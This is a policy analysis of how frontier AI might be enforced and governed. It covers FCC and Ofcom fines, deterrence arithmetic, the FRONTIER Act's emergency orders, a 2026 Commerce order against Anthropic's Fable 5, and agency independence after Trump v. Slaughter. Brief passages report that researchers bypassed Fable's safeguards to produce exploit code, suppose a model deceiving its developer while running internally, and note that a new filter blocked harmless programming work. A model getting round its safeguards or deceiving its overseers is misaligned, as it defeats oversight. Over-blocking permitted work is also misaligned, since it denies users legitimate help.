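In *FCC v. AT&T, Inc* (June 2026), eight U.S. Supreme Court justices upheld the FCC's procedure for fines because a forfeiture order does not oblige anybody to pay. The SEC could take its penalties out of a person's wages, but an unpaid FCC fine does not even accrue interest. The FCC also cannot hold an unpaid fine against the company in other proceedings, although it can consider the underlying facts. Justice Thomas agreed about the Seventh Amendment but would have given the companies their money back because they had paid believing they had to.

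The FCC therefore kept its power to fine, but companies now know they can ignore an FCC fine until the government wins a trial. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) suggests that more companies may do so, which would give the Justice Department more say over which rules the government enforces. The fines were also small for such large companies. AT&T's $57 million fine equalled roughly four hours of its 2024 revenue, which was about $122 billion.

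Under the July U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act, the attorney general would sue a developer directly, so the case would begin in a court that can provide a jury. But the regulator, an under secretary for AI security who would know most about the breach, could neither impose a fine nor sue for one. State attorneys general could sue over reporting and assessment failures if they had opted in to receive the relevant reports, which would help if the Justice Department were unwilling to sue.

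### Robocall fines and the money received

The FCC's record on robocalls, which are automated calls with a recorded or artificial voice, shows that a regulator can impose large fines and collect almost none of the money. The *Wall Street Journal* found through a records request that the agency had imposed $208 million in fines over about four years and collected $6,790, according to Harton (2019). Jessica Rosenworcel, then an FCC commissioner, told a House hearing that the approach was "like trying to empty the ocean with a teaspoon" (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2019).

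Collection of fines has remained poor. The FCC referred nine robocall cases to the Justice Department between January 2018 and November 2023, and the department actively pursued two, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026). The same review reports that the department recovered $9.9 million from an Idaho man in 2024, but the FCC's *Report to Congress on Robocalls* (2025) puts the total collected that year at zero. Most likely, a court ordered the man to pay and he had not done so.

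One of the unpaid cases involved AI. In January 2024 a political consultant, Steve Kramer, sent New Hampshire voters a call that used an AI-generated copy of President Biden's voice to discourage them from voting in the primary. The FCC proposed a $6 million fine in May, confirmed it in September and referred the case to the Justice Department in December. That was quick by the FCC's standards, but after almost a year the government still had to sue to collect any money.

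Many robocallers are hard to find, live abroad or have no money. A large American AI developer has offices and bank accounts, so the government could collect fines from it much more easily, but the Justice Department's other priorities would still be a problem. Senator Ben Ray Luján's FCC Legal Enforcement Act would let the FCC sue over robocall fines if the department had not acted within 120 days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Luján Bill Would Let FCC Collect Robocall Fines*. An AI statute could copy that rule, preferably with a shorter wait.

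The FCC has done better against companies that need its cooperation. Lingo Telecom, which carried Kramer's calls, faced a proposed fine of $2 million and settled for $1 million within three months. Phone companies have a strong reason to settle because the FCC can remove them from a database of approved providers, and other networks must then refuse their calls. A frontier developer that needed a licence would be in much the same position.

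### Ofcom's fines and court orders

Ofcom can fine companies itself, without a government department suing on its behalf. Under the Online Safety Act, it sends a company a provisional notice, considers the reply and then issues a final decision, which can order specific fixes as well as a fine. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and Ofcom can add a daily penalty if the breach continues. The company can appeal to a tribunal. If it neither pays nor appeals, Ofcom can enforce the fine through the courts.

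Ofcom's fines have been far below the maximum. By January 2026, ten months after the first duties became enforceable, it had investigated more than 90 platforms and issued six fines. The largest was £1 million, against AVS Group, which ran 18 pornography sites without effective age checks. Most of the companies were small and some ignored Ofcom altogether, so these cases are weak evidence of how it would treat a very large one.

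Ofcom's telecoms work is more informative. In June 2023 a fault at BT stopped nearly 14,000 emergency calls from getting through. Ofcom found that BT had been badly prepared and fined it £17.5 million the following year. BT paid, but the fine was less than 0.1% of its annual revenue, which shows that a regulator with the power to impose large fines won't necessarily use it.

If a site ignores a fine, Ofcom can seek a court order to payment companies, advertisers or internet providers. In urgent cases it can seek an interim order by showing only that a breach is likely and that the potential harm is too serious to wait. Ofcom had not obtained any of these orders by the end of 2025. The approach is useful for AI because the orders apply to other companies, which usually have more to lose than the offender. A frontier model needs a data centre, so the equivalent would be an order to the cloud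 company that runs the data centre.

### How large a fine has to be

Economists have a simple condition for deterrence, which goes back to Gary Becker's work on crime in 1968. If *p* is the probability that the government catches a company and makes it pay, *F* is the fine and *G* is what the company gains by breaking the rule, then the fine deters a company that cares only about its expected profit if

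*p* × *F* ≥ *G*.

Dividing both sides by *p* gives the smallest fine that works, *G*/*p*. A company with a 50% chance of escaping has to face a fine of at least twice its gain.

Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or about $185 million a day. The FRONTIER Act's main penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and each day a violation continues counts separately. One continuing violation would cost a company of that size up to about 0.5% of its daily revenue.

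Suppose a large developer's safety framework calls for a month of testing, but the company skips it and releases the model 30 days early. The July bill would require the company to follow its framework. Assume the new model adds 5% to revenue during those 30 days and the violation has a 50% chance of being detected.

- The gain is 5% of $185 million, or about $9.2 million a day, which comes to $277 million over 30 days.
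- The fine must be at least $277 million divided by 0.5, or about $550 million.
- One violation lasting 30 days would bring a fine of at most $30 million, and the company would expect to pay half of that on average.

The company would therefore risk an expected $15 million to gain $277 million. Both assumptions are guesses, and the answer depends heavily on them.

| Extra revenue from early release | Fine needed if detection is 10% | If detection is 50% | If detection is 90% |
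|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $550 million | $110 million | $62 million |
| 5% | $2.8 billion | $550 million | $310 million |
| 20% | $11 billion | $2.2 billion | $1.2 billion |

The calculation overstates the gain by counting revenue rather than profit, since running a model is expensive, but it leaves out the advantage of getting ahead of a competitor, which may be worth more than a month's sales. It also leaves out lawsuits and damage to the company's reputation. Finally, it assumes that a company always pays if it is caught. If the Justice Department pursued only two cases in nine, as it did with robocalls, the chance of paying would fall from 50% to about 11%, and the necessary fine would rise to about $2.5 billion.

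A developer can also be fined for several violations at once. If it skipped its tests, published a misleading report on the model and obstructed its assessor, each breach could bring its own fine of $1 million a day. But it would take 19 separate violations, all lasting the full 30 days, to reach $550 million.

Injunctions would probably do more than fines. The attorney general could ask a court to order compliance, and a company that defied the court would be in contempt. If a judge stopped the release after five days, the company's gain would fall to $46 million and the necessary fine to about $92 million. Early detection makes a penalty more likely and leaves the company less time to profit.

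#### Penalties in other laws

| Law | Maximum civil penalty | Maximum for a company earning $68 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | The same |
| FRONTIER Act, ordinary duties | $1 million per violation per day | $30 million for one month-long violation |
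| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater | About $2 billion |
| UK Online Safety Act | 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater | About $6.8 billion |

The last column uses four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. On the assumptions above, a fine of 10% of revenue would deter the early release even if the chance of detection were only 4%. However, both European laws base the maximum fine on revenue from the company's last full financial year. If revenue had grown tenfold since then, Britain's maximum would fall to $680 million.

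A maximum fine based on a percentage of revenue also doesn't work for a company with no revenue, such as the invented Corrie Labs. Its maximum fine in Britain would be £18 million. Congress could base the maximum on revenue or AI spending, whichever is larger, and calculate both from the latest quarter. It could also copy a general rule in federal criminal law that allows a fine of twice the offender's gain, which is the amount the formula gives when the chance of detection is 50%.

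If a model helped to kill thousands of people, the losses could bankrupt its developer, and even a very large fine would then have little effect. Fines therefore work best against skipped tests and late reports, which happen while the company still has money to lose and time to fix the problem. The regulator also needs the power to stop a model when a catastrophe is close.

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

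Section 8 of the bill gives that power to the secretary of commerce. The secretary would have to consult the under secretary, but could issue an order over the under secretary's objection. An order could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model. It could be narrow, for example cutting off one group of customers or allowing use only with a particular safeguard.

The secretary must find that the activity presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". A risk can be present today even if the harm is years away, so the definition, read literally, would cover any model that now poses a material risk of catastrophe. That gives the secretary much more discretion than the ordinary meaning of "imminent", which suggests a disaster about to happen. A developer would argue for the narrower reading, and a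 court would have to decide between the two.

The secretary could start with a provisional order, based only on a preliminary determination. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the secretary explained in writing why there was no time. A final order requires a full written finding that gives the facts and the main reasons. Suppose the secretary serves a provisional order on Aldgate, the invented chatbot company, on 1 March, and Aldgate takes as long as it can to ask for a hearing.

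| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The provisional order takes effect |
| 11 March | Last day for Aldgate to request a hearing |
| 10 April | Last day for the secretary to decide the case |
| 15 April | The provisional order lapses unless the secretary has issued a final one |
| 25 April | Last day for a court to set a timetable, if Aldgate sued on 15 April |
| 14 July | A final order issued on 15 April lapses unless the secretary renews it |

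At the hearing, the secretary would have to show Aldgate the information behind the order and prove that "adequate evidence" supports it. But the secretary, or an officer the secretary chooses, would also judge the case. Final orders last 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that time. The secretary could not repeat a provisional order on the same facts to prolong a weak case.

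Aldgate could not challenge the provisional order in court until a final order replaced it, unless it claimed that the law itself was unconstitutional. It might therefore have to wait 45 days to sue. Aldgate's revenue has averaged about $27 million a day over three years, so a mistaken order against all its models could cost it $1.2 billion by then, and the bill provides no compensation. The federal trial court in Washington, DC, would then hear the case quickly, but the order would stay in force unless the judge suspended it. The judge could overturn the order for being arbitrary or unlawful, which would be hard for Aldgate to prove.

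#### Copies, partners and stored weights

An order would also cover versions of the model that Aldgate had fine-tuned, compressed or merged with another model. It would also cover later models trained largely on the original's outputs, so a developer could not evade the order by training a replacement. That rule would not cover a model that already existed on 1 March, so the secretary would need to name it.

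The order would bind Aldgate's affiliates and anyone who knew of it and helped Aldgate break it. A cloud company that knowingly kept running the model could therefore be liable. But the order would not bind a rival that had independently trained its own model on Aldgate's outputs. If the rival had never used 10²⁶ or more operations to train a model, the secretary could not issue a separate order against it either.

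The power to issue orders may also not cover storage. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes the danger from storing a model, because somebody might steal the weights, but the power mentions only development, deployment and internal use. The secretary could forbid Aldgate to use a model until it improved security, but might not be able to make Aldgate protect a model it had already switched off. Adding the word "storage" to the power would fix this.

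#### The penalty for disobeying

Breaking an emergency order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, which is only about 5% of revenue for a company earning $185 million a day. If the banned model brought in half of the company's sales, paying the fine and carrying on would be profitable. The deterrent is instead a prison sentence of up to ten years for anyone who wilfully broke an order or directed others to. The attorney general could also get an injunction without proving the irreparable harm that courts usually require. State attorneys general have no role here, so nobody could enforce the order if the Justice Department refused to act.

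### The order against Fable 5

The Commerce Department has already stopped a frontier model without any such statute. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was meant for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to trusted organisations for defensive security work. On 12 June the department ordered Anthropic to suspend access by all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and its own employees. Anthropic could not check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

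Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter did not give specific details of the national security concern. The company later learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company tested other models, several less capable ones could identify the same flaws, and all of them could produce the same code.

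Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the danger, and the government did not publish its account. But the company reported that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If that is right, the department stopped a product used around the world over a problem that its own experts would not have considered serious.

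The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on X that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, as Bove (2026) reported. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also interrupted harmless programming work more often.

#### Export law as an emergency power

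The department most likely acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive* (2026). That law lets officials privately inform a company by letter that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Officials have often used these letters to stop sales of chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers. An order covering every foreign national in the world was unprecedented.

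| | June 2026 order | FRONTIER Act emergency order |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons given to the developer | No specific details in the letter | Preliminary basis at first; full written finding for a final order |
| Chance to respond | After the models went offline | Beforehand, unless there is no time |
| Publication | None | Final orders, with redactions |
| Time limit | None announced | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days |
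| Conditions for lifting it | Settled in private talks | Stated in the order |
| Court review | Very limited, because Congress exempted export controls from the usual procedure | Available once the order is final |
| Internal use | Foreign employees only | Anyone the secretary specifies |

The last row matters most for loss of control. An export order restricts who can obtain a technology, so Anthropic's American staff could lawfully have kept using both models. If the danger had been that Mythos was deceiving its developer, the June order would have left it running inside the company.

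The conditions for lifting an order also matter. When access to Fable returned, Anthropic announced that it would give officials earlier access to its models, dedicated staff and a significant amount of computing power for government testing. Some of this continued earlier work, and much of it may be worthwhile, but outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic offered any of it in exchange for getting Fable back. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary would have to state the conditions at the start and lift the order once the developer met them, which would make it harder to bargain for unrelated favours.

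It is less clear whether the bill would have prevented the June order, because officials could try to avoid its ban on using other laws by giving a different reason for the order. The order would be unenforceable if a developer could show that catastrophic risk was the real reason, but that would be hard to show from a letter that gave no details.

It is also uncertain whether Fable would have met the bill's test for catastrophic risk. One kind of catastrophic risk is help with a cyber weapon that is "not publicly available". Anthropic would have pointed out that anybody could get the same help from rival models. But the bill's exception for public information covers only sources "other than a foundation model", which suggests that help available from other AI models does not count as public. The government would still have had to show that the help could materially contribute to harm above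 the bill's thresholds, and the few flaws Anthropic described seem unlikely to meet that requirement.

### Safeguards against arbitrary orders

A government that can stop a company's main product within hours can use that power to punish a company it dislikes. Just Security reports speculation that officials had singled out Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply-chain risk in February. There is no public proof of this. Because the June order was secret, the suspicion was difficult to dispel, and competitors could not learn from the order what to avoid.

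Anthropic still supports a government power to block unsafe releases, provided the power comes from a statute and rests on technical facts. It also warned that no developer could release anything if officials treated every narrow way around a model's safeguards as grounds for a recall. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, it has begun drafting a scale for judging such flaws by how much they add to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much work an attacker would need to use them, and how easily others could discover them. The Amazon finding would score low on at least the first criterion. The companies should not have the last word on a scale used to decide when the government may stop their products, but a regulator could adapt it and publish the result.

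The FRONTIER Act gives the secretary a reason not to publish methods for technical assessments. Before making a full finding, the secretary would have to apply any relevant methods the department had published and include the results. If the department had published none, the secretary could skip the assessment. Congress could remove that incentive by setting a deadline for publishing the methods and requiring an assessment for every final order. Provisional orders should stay exempt, because a new danger may not fit any published test.

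The 45-day wait for a judge is longer than it needs to be. When the Federal Aviation Administration grounds a pilot or an airline in an emergency, the pilot or airline has two days to ask the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, to review whether the emergency is real. The board must answer within five days, and the full appeal takes up to 60 days. A similar check on AI orders would require reviewers with security clearances and technical advisers on call. The public would lose little protection, because the model could stay offline during the initial review. A secretary who knew that an outsider would soon read the evidence would also be less likely to issue an order without evidence.

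Officials would also be less tempted to misuse emergency orders if they had a milder power. Ofcom can order a company to make a specific fix without claiming that disaster is near. The FRONTIER Act has no clear equivalent between a fine and an emergency order, so a secretary worried about a developer's weak monitoring would have to wait or stretch the meaning of "imminent".

Thomas proposes a more gradual set of sanctions for an industry-run body. Its staff would first try to settle a disputed finding by getting the developer to fix the problem. They could also require extra tests for a borderline model or closer monitoring of a company that kept breaking the rules. The government supervisor would focus on suspensions and large fines. A developer could appeal to the body's board, then to the supervisor and finally to a federal court. This process is too slow for an emergency, but it would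 suit the more common case in which a model's safeguards are inadequate and there is still time to improve them.

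## Independence, funding and staff

Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could take a developer's main product offline, and the president can dismiss the commerce secretary at any time. A president who wanted to protect one company or punish another would need only a cooperative secretary. Communications regulators have several features meant to make such interference harder, but since June 2026 Congress has probably been unable to give an AI regulator the strongest of them.

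### How the FCC and Ofcom keep politicians at a distance

A president who wants a decision from a commission must persuade several people instead of one. Fixed terms that run past an election leave a new president with some of the last president's appointees, and a limit on members from one party keeps a few critics on the commission. If members are protected from dismissal, the president can remove them only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. Fees from the regulated industry are meant to stop legislators from punishing an agency through its budget.

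| | FCC | Ofcom |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Five commissioners, one of whom the president makes chairman | A board with a non-executive majority, plus a chief executive |
| Appointment | President, with the Senate's consent | Mostly UK ministers |
| Terms | Five years | Fixed; the last chair served four years |
| Party balance | No more than three from one party | No rule |
| Dismissal | No protection in the statute | Only on listed grounds, such as misbehaviour or a conflict of interest |
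| Money | Industry fees and auction receipts, up to a limit Congress sets each year | Industry fees and spectrum receipts, under a government spending cap |

The FCC's statute does not protect commissioners from dismissal because Congress passed it in 1934, when the leading precedent suggested that presidents could dismiss such officials freely. The Supreme Court did not uphold a limit on dismissals until the following year. Lawyers later assumed that FCC commissioners were protected too, but Congress never wrote that protection into the statute.

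The industry fees that fund the FCC give it less freedom than they appear to. They have covered its ordinary budget since 2009, but it cannot spend them without Congress's approval. The FCC suspended most of its operations when the federal government shut down for 43 days in the autumn of 2025.

British ministers influence Ofcom mainly through appointments. In 2021 an interview panel found the government's favoured candidate for chair, the former newspaper editor Paul Dacre, unsuitable. Ministers reran the recruitment so that he could apply again, but he eventually withdrew. Legal protection can also be weaker than it seems. In January 2025 the chair of Britain's competition authority stepped down under pressure from ministers who wanted more focus on economic growth.

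Commissions can also deadlock. The FCC had two Democrats and two Republicans from January 2021 until September 2023 because the Senate would not confirm a fifth member, so it could not restore net neutrality in that period. A frontier AI regulator could not wait 32 months to act, so its chair would need the power to issue a provisional emergency order alone.

### *Trump v. Slaughter*

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed both Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The law allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". He alleged none of these and told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, relying on *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 case that upheld the same clause.

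The Supreme Court ruled against Slaughter by six votes to three on 29 June in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). It reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who answers to the voters. Officials who use that power must answer to the president, and they do so only if the president can dismiss them. The Court counted the FTC's powers to write binding rules, decide cases and sue companies as executive power, and it overruled whatever was left of *Humphrey's Executor*. Justice Sotomayor's dissent pointed out that the Constitution does not mention dismissal and that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887.

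The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, kept its independence. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court voted five to four to leave Governor Lisa Cook in office while she fought her dismissal over alleged false statements on mortgage agreements. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the majority reasoned that the Fed follows the tradition of the first national banks, which the founders had kept free of presidential control because they feared political manipulation of money. An AI regulator has no such history, and Congress could not give it the same independence by placing it inside the Fed, because the exception depends on monetary policy.

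The ruling formally covers only the FTC, but Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Overturns Independent Agency Removal Protections* (2026) expects it to invalidate similar removal protections at other agencies, including the energy regulator FERC. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the Court's test is broad, since it treats an agency as exercising executive power whenever it carries out a mandate from Congress against private parties. A commission that could license, fine or stop a developer would meet that test. The ruling changes little for the three main AI bills, since each already puts the Commerce Department in charge.

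*Slaughter* also affects who should review emergency orders. The president can probably now also remove members of the National Transportation Safety Board, which reviews the aviation regulator's orders, at will. A federal judge, who has life tenure, would be a safer choice to review AI orders. The Court left open whether Congress can still protect judges of specialised courts, such as the Tax Court, from removal.

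### Political pressure at the FCC

In 2025 critics accused the FCC of using its powers for the president's benefit, although it had five seats, fixed terms and a limit on how many commissioners could belong to one party. That July it approved the $8 billion merger of Paramount, which owns CBS, with the film company Skydance. Three weeks earlier, Paramount had agreed to pay $16 million to settle Trump's personal lawsuit over a CBS interview with Kamala Harris. Skydance promised to appoint an ombudsman to review complaints of bias at CBS and to have no diversity programmes.

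FCC chairman Brendan Carr said the lawsuit had nothing to do with the review, and he welcomed the promises as a way to rebuild trust in the news. Commissioner Gomez, the only Democrat, voted against the merger and objected that the government was interfering in a newsroom's decisions. By law, the FCC can approve such a merger only if it finds that the merger serves the public interest, a standard vague enough to support either view.

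In September 2025 Carr criticised remarks by the ABC comedian Jimmy Kimmel about the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. "We can do this the easy way or the hard way," Carr said on a podcast. Within hours Nexstar, a station owner seeking the FCC's approval for a $6.2 billion takeover, dropped the show, and ABC suspended it for almost a week. Carr argued that broadcasters use public airwaves on condition that they serve the public, and that local stations had made their own decision. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, compared Carr's words to a gangster's threat.

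Presidents of both parties have pressured the FCC. In November 2014 Barack Obama publicly urged it to regulate internet providers as common carriers, and it did so three months later. But Obama asked for a general rule, which the FCC had to justify in public and defend in court. The pressure over Paramount and Kimmel relied on individual approvals that companies badly wanted. A frontier AI regulator that had to clear each release would have many more such approvals to give.

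The government's AI testers have also had political trouble. In June 2026 the Office of Senator Budd (2026) wrote to White House officials about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. In July CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months in the job, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The article gives no reason, so his resignation is not evidence of political pressure.

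#### The argument for elected control

The majority in *Slaughter* wanted somebody whom voters could hold responsible. That is a serious argument for frontier AI, because the central decisions are partly value judgements. A tester can estimate how much a model would help someone make a pathogen, but testing can't settle whether the model's medical benefits justify that risk. If an independent commission banned a model that would have saved many lives, or allowed one that killed people, voters would have no direct way to remove its members. A president can also coordinate the regulator with the military and intelligence agencies.

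However, elections are a weak check on decisions that risk a rare catastrophe. A president gets the economic benefit of a quick release now, while any disaster may happen under a later president. Voters also cannot punish a decision they never hear about. If elected officials control the regulator, the reasons for their decisions should be public wherever security allows, as they would be for final orders under the FRONTIER Act.

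Justice Gorsuch, who joined the majority, warned separately that Congress gave agencies wide powers when it believed they would be independent, and that presidents now control those powers. That is a reason for a new AI statute to define each power narrowly, particularly the power to stop a model.

### Evidence from telecoms

When a customer of a new phone company calls someone on the former monopoly's network, the new company pays a connection charge that the regulator usually controls. A high charge protects the former monopoly. In a 2006 paper, Geoff Edwards and Leonard Waverman compared these charges in 15 European Union countries between 1997 and 2003, and scored each regulator's independence on features such as its funding and how its members were appointed. Charges were higher where the state owned more of the former monopoly, but this effect was weaker where the regulator was more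 independent.

The finding suggests that independence helps most when the government has a stake in a regulated company. The US government doesn't own the leading AI developers, but it buys their models and relies on them to stay ahead of China, so it has reasons to regulate them leniently. The comparison is limited because countries with independent regulators may also have been better governed in other ways, and because it is easier to tell whether a phone charge is too high than whether a safety decision is too lenient.

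A phone company spends heavily on cables that it cannot move, so a government can wait until they are in the ground and then force prices down. A company that expects this will not invest. In 1994, Brian Levy and Pablo Spiller compared Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom, and found that private investment depended on limits on the government that it could not easily change and that courts or similar bodies would enforce.

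Jamaica tried both approaches, and a separate commission was not enough by itself to sustain investment. Under a commission with wide discretion, set up in the 1960s, the phone company could not get the price rises it wanted and investment dried up. In 1987 a new licence promised the company a return of 17.5% to 20%, enforceable in court, and investment recovered.

For AI, this favours limits that would still work after a president replaced the regulator's leaders, such as written conditions for lifting an order and quick access to a judge. These limits protect developers from a regulator that does too much, but the public also needs protection from one that does nothing because the president likes the company. American courts rarely review an agency's decision not to enforce the law.

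Congress could make inaction harder to hide. When a licensed assessor warned of an imminent catastrophic risk, the FRONTIER Act could require the commerce secretary to decide within, say, five days whether to issue an emergency order, and to send written reasons to the relevant congressional committees. The president would keep control, but would have to accept responsibility if the model were left running.

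### Replacing protection from dismissal

If Congress cannot protect the members of his proposed commission from dismissal, Sunstein suggests that the president publicly promise to dismiss them only for cause. He admits that nobody could enforce the promise but thinks it could still be important. The FBI's history gives some support to both points. Congress set a ten-year term for its director in 1976 without restricting dismissal, and presidents fired only one director in the next 40 years. Trump fired James Comey in 2017, and Christopher Wray resigned before the end of his term after Trump announced a replacement.

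A promise would therefore be worth having, but a developer planning several years ahead could not rely on it because it would not bind the next president. A president could also keep the promise and get the same result by telling members what to do, so it should also rule out instructions about particular companies.

#### Quorums and larger majorities

The Congressional Research Service suggests procedures that might survive *Slaughter*, such as requiring a larger majority or a quorum, the minimum number of members who must take part in a decision. The FCC's quorum is three and the president's party can hold three seats, so that party can act alone. A quorum of four would require at least one member from outside the party to take part.

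But a president who can dismiss opponents can also leave their seats empty. The FTC has five seats, but it approved the release of its 2027 budget request by a vote of 2–0. If the AI regulator needed a high quorum, vacancies like these would stop it from acting, which might suit a president who opposed regulation. A better design would require a larger majority only for loosening a safety rule. The regulator could then issue an emergency order with few members, while a president could not quietly weaken its rules through two loyal appointees.

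#### A private board

Thomas sees a private body as the best remaining source of independence. The board of his proposed SRO would be a non-profit that the president could not dismiss. Members would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. Independent members would outnumber industry members by two or three. The margin is similar at FINRA, the brokers' SRO, whose board has 12 public members and 10 from the industry.

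The Constitution limits this board's power. A self-regulatory organisation's rules need approval from a government supervisor, whom the president can dismiss. In November 2024 a federal appeals court also found that FINRA probably could not expel a broker before the SEC had reviewed the decision. An AI board could insist on strict tests, but a president's appointee would finally decide whether a developer had to stop.

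A court might also treat the board as part of the government, even if it is set up as a private body. Congress set up an accounting regulator in 2002 as a non-profit corporation, but the SEC appoints its members, and in 2010 the Supreme Court treated it as part of the government. Thomas suggests that the AI statute name the first independent members or have a committee choose them. If officials still controlled later appointments, a court might apply *Slaughter* to the board.

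Thomas's plan would also let industry veto new independent members, because each would need the support of a majority of the industry members and a majority of the existing independent members. He wants candidates whom the companies respect, but with so few companies, nobody who has strongly criticised them would probably get a seat. A nominating committee without industry votes would be safer.

#### A standards board and a protected tester

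Gadinis's proposed accounting-style board would protect the wording of an AI standard better than Thomas's plan would, because officials could at most veto appointments to the board and could not edit what it wrote.

A president could still put pressure on the agency that enforced the standard. NTIA's *Financial Assurance* explains that American accounting rules have legal force because the SEC recognises the board that writes them, after finding that the board meets criteria set by Congress. A president could tell an AI supervisor to withdraw its recognition of the body that writes AI standards. The withdrawal would be public and the supervisor would have to explain it, unlike a private phone call to a tester.

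In *Slaughter*, the Court accepted that an agency with no executive power may fall outside its rule, so Congress could also try giving fixed, protected terms to the leaders of a body that only tested models and published its findings. A separate regulator, answerable to the president, would force developers to give the body access and would decide what to do about the results. The president could still refuse to act, but could not fire the body's leaders for reporting a danger.

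Courts have not tested this arrangement, and opponents would argue that testing is part of enforcement. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, offers a more secure version. Its head serves a 15-year term and cannot be dismissed by the president. The office can investigate and report but cannot enforce the law, so it could check the testers' work and tell Congress if officials suppressed a result.

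Britain faces none of these constitutional problems. Parliament could give an AI regulator Ofcom's protections or stronger ones. It has not done so for AISI, which is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and would need separate legal status to be independent.

### Capture and the revolving door

Independence from politicians does not protect a regulator from industry influence, and may leave it with fewer allies against a powerful company. The usual worry is the revolving door, the movement of staff between an agency and the firms it regulates. In 2011, four months after voting to approve Comcast's takeover of NBCUniversal, FCC commissioner Meredith Attwell Baker announced that she was leaving to join Comcast. But as FCC chair, Tom Wheeler adopted net-neutrality rules that the cable and wireless industries fought, even though he had previously led both industries'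 lobbying groups.

Studies of votes at the FCC suggest that a commissioner's background has a modest effect on how they vote. William Gormley examined votes from the mid-1970s and found that former broadcasters were friendlier to broadcasting, though party mattered more. Jeffrey Cohen's 1986 study of two earlier decades also found a small effect of industry experience. Commissioners who later took industry jobs became friendlier to the industry mainly in their last year. Only a few dozen people served in these periods, so neither study can separate the effect of a job from the views of people who choose it.

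A frontier AI regulator would be more exposed to conflicts of interest than the FCC, because so few companies employ the experts it needs and many of those experts own shares in them. At a minimum, the regulator should make staff sell shares in developers and keep recruits off cases involving their last employer. It could also pay departing staff to wait before joining a developer. If 15 of 100 engineers left each year and each received a year's salary of $1 million to wait, the scheme would cost $15 million a year.

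Banning the regulator from hiring people from industry would do more harm than good, because the regulator would then depend on companies to explain their own models. Thomas usefully suggests that safety officers who sign off on tests at developers could hold a professional licence from the SRO. They would risk losing the licence if they approved a bad result, and other employers would recognise it.

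### Budgets and pay

| Body | Annual budget | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| FCC | $531.0 million requested for 2027 | 1,294 requested, down from 1,404 |
| Ofcom | £227.6 million in 2025/26, including £72.6 million for online safety | 1,682 |
| AISI | £66 million | More than 100 technical staff, plus others |
| CAISI | $11.0 million, with $28.0 million requested for 2027 | Not itemised |
| EU AI Office | Reportedly €46.5 million to set it up in 2024 | More than 125 in 2025 |

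The figures for the communications regulators come from the FCC's budget request and Ofcom's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26*. AISI publishes its own funding, and *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives CAISI's. The FCC and Ofcom do far more than test AI models, so their totals are not targets for an AI regulator. AISI and CAISI are fairer to compare because both are testing bodies, and AISI has about eight times CAISI's current budget even though most leading developers are American.

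Some members of Congress want to close that gap. FedScoop reported that Representative Jay Obernolte offered an amendment to raise CAISI's funding to $100 million but withdrew it because nobody yet knew what the agency would need. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, would have supported it.

Thomas gives about $1 million a year as a benchmark for paying a high-quality AI engineer. The normal federal salary scale stops just below $200,000. A regulator with 100 engineers at Thomas's figure would also need other staff, such as lawyers, investigators and security officers. Suppose it had 200 of these other staff, each costing about $234,000 including benefits, the average for an employee in the FCC's fee-funded budget. Ofcom's non-staff spending is roughly £42,000 per employee, or about $55,000 at $1.33 to the pound.

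- 100 engineers at $1 million cost $100 million.
- 200 other staff at $234,000 cost $47 million.
- Offices, computers and other costs for 300 people, at $55,000 each, come to about $17 million.

The total is about $164 million a year, almost six times what the administration requested for CAISI. It leaves out the computing power for large tests, which the statute could require developers to supply.

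The regulator may not need to pay each engineer a million dollars. AISI has advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000, or $193,000, and has still hired leaders from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At that salary, 100 engineers would cost $19 million and the whole body about $83 million. Many people will accept less money to work on safety inside government, especially if they have already earned a lot in industry. But the number of such people is limited, and companies can easily hire back those who took a large pay cut. The regulator could pay most of its engineers AISI salaries and save the highest salaries for a few specialists it could not otherwise recruit.

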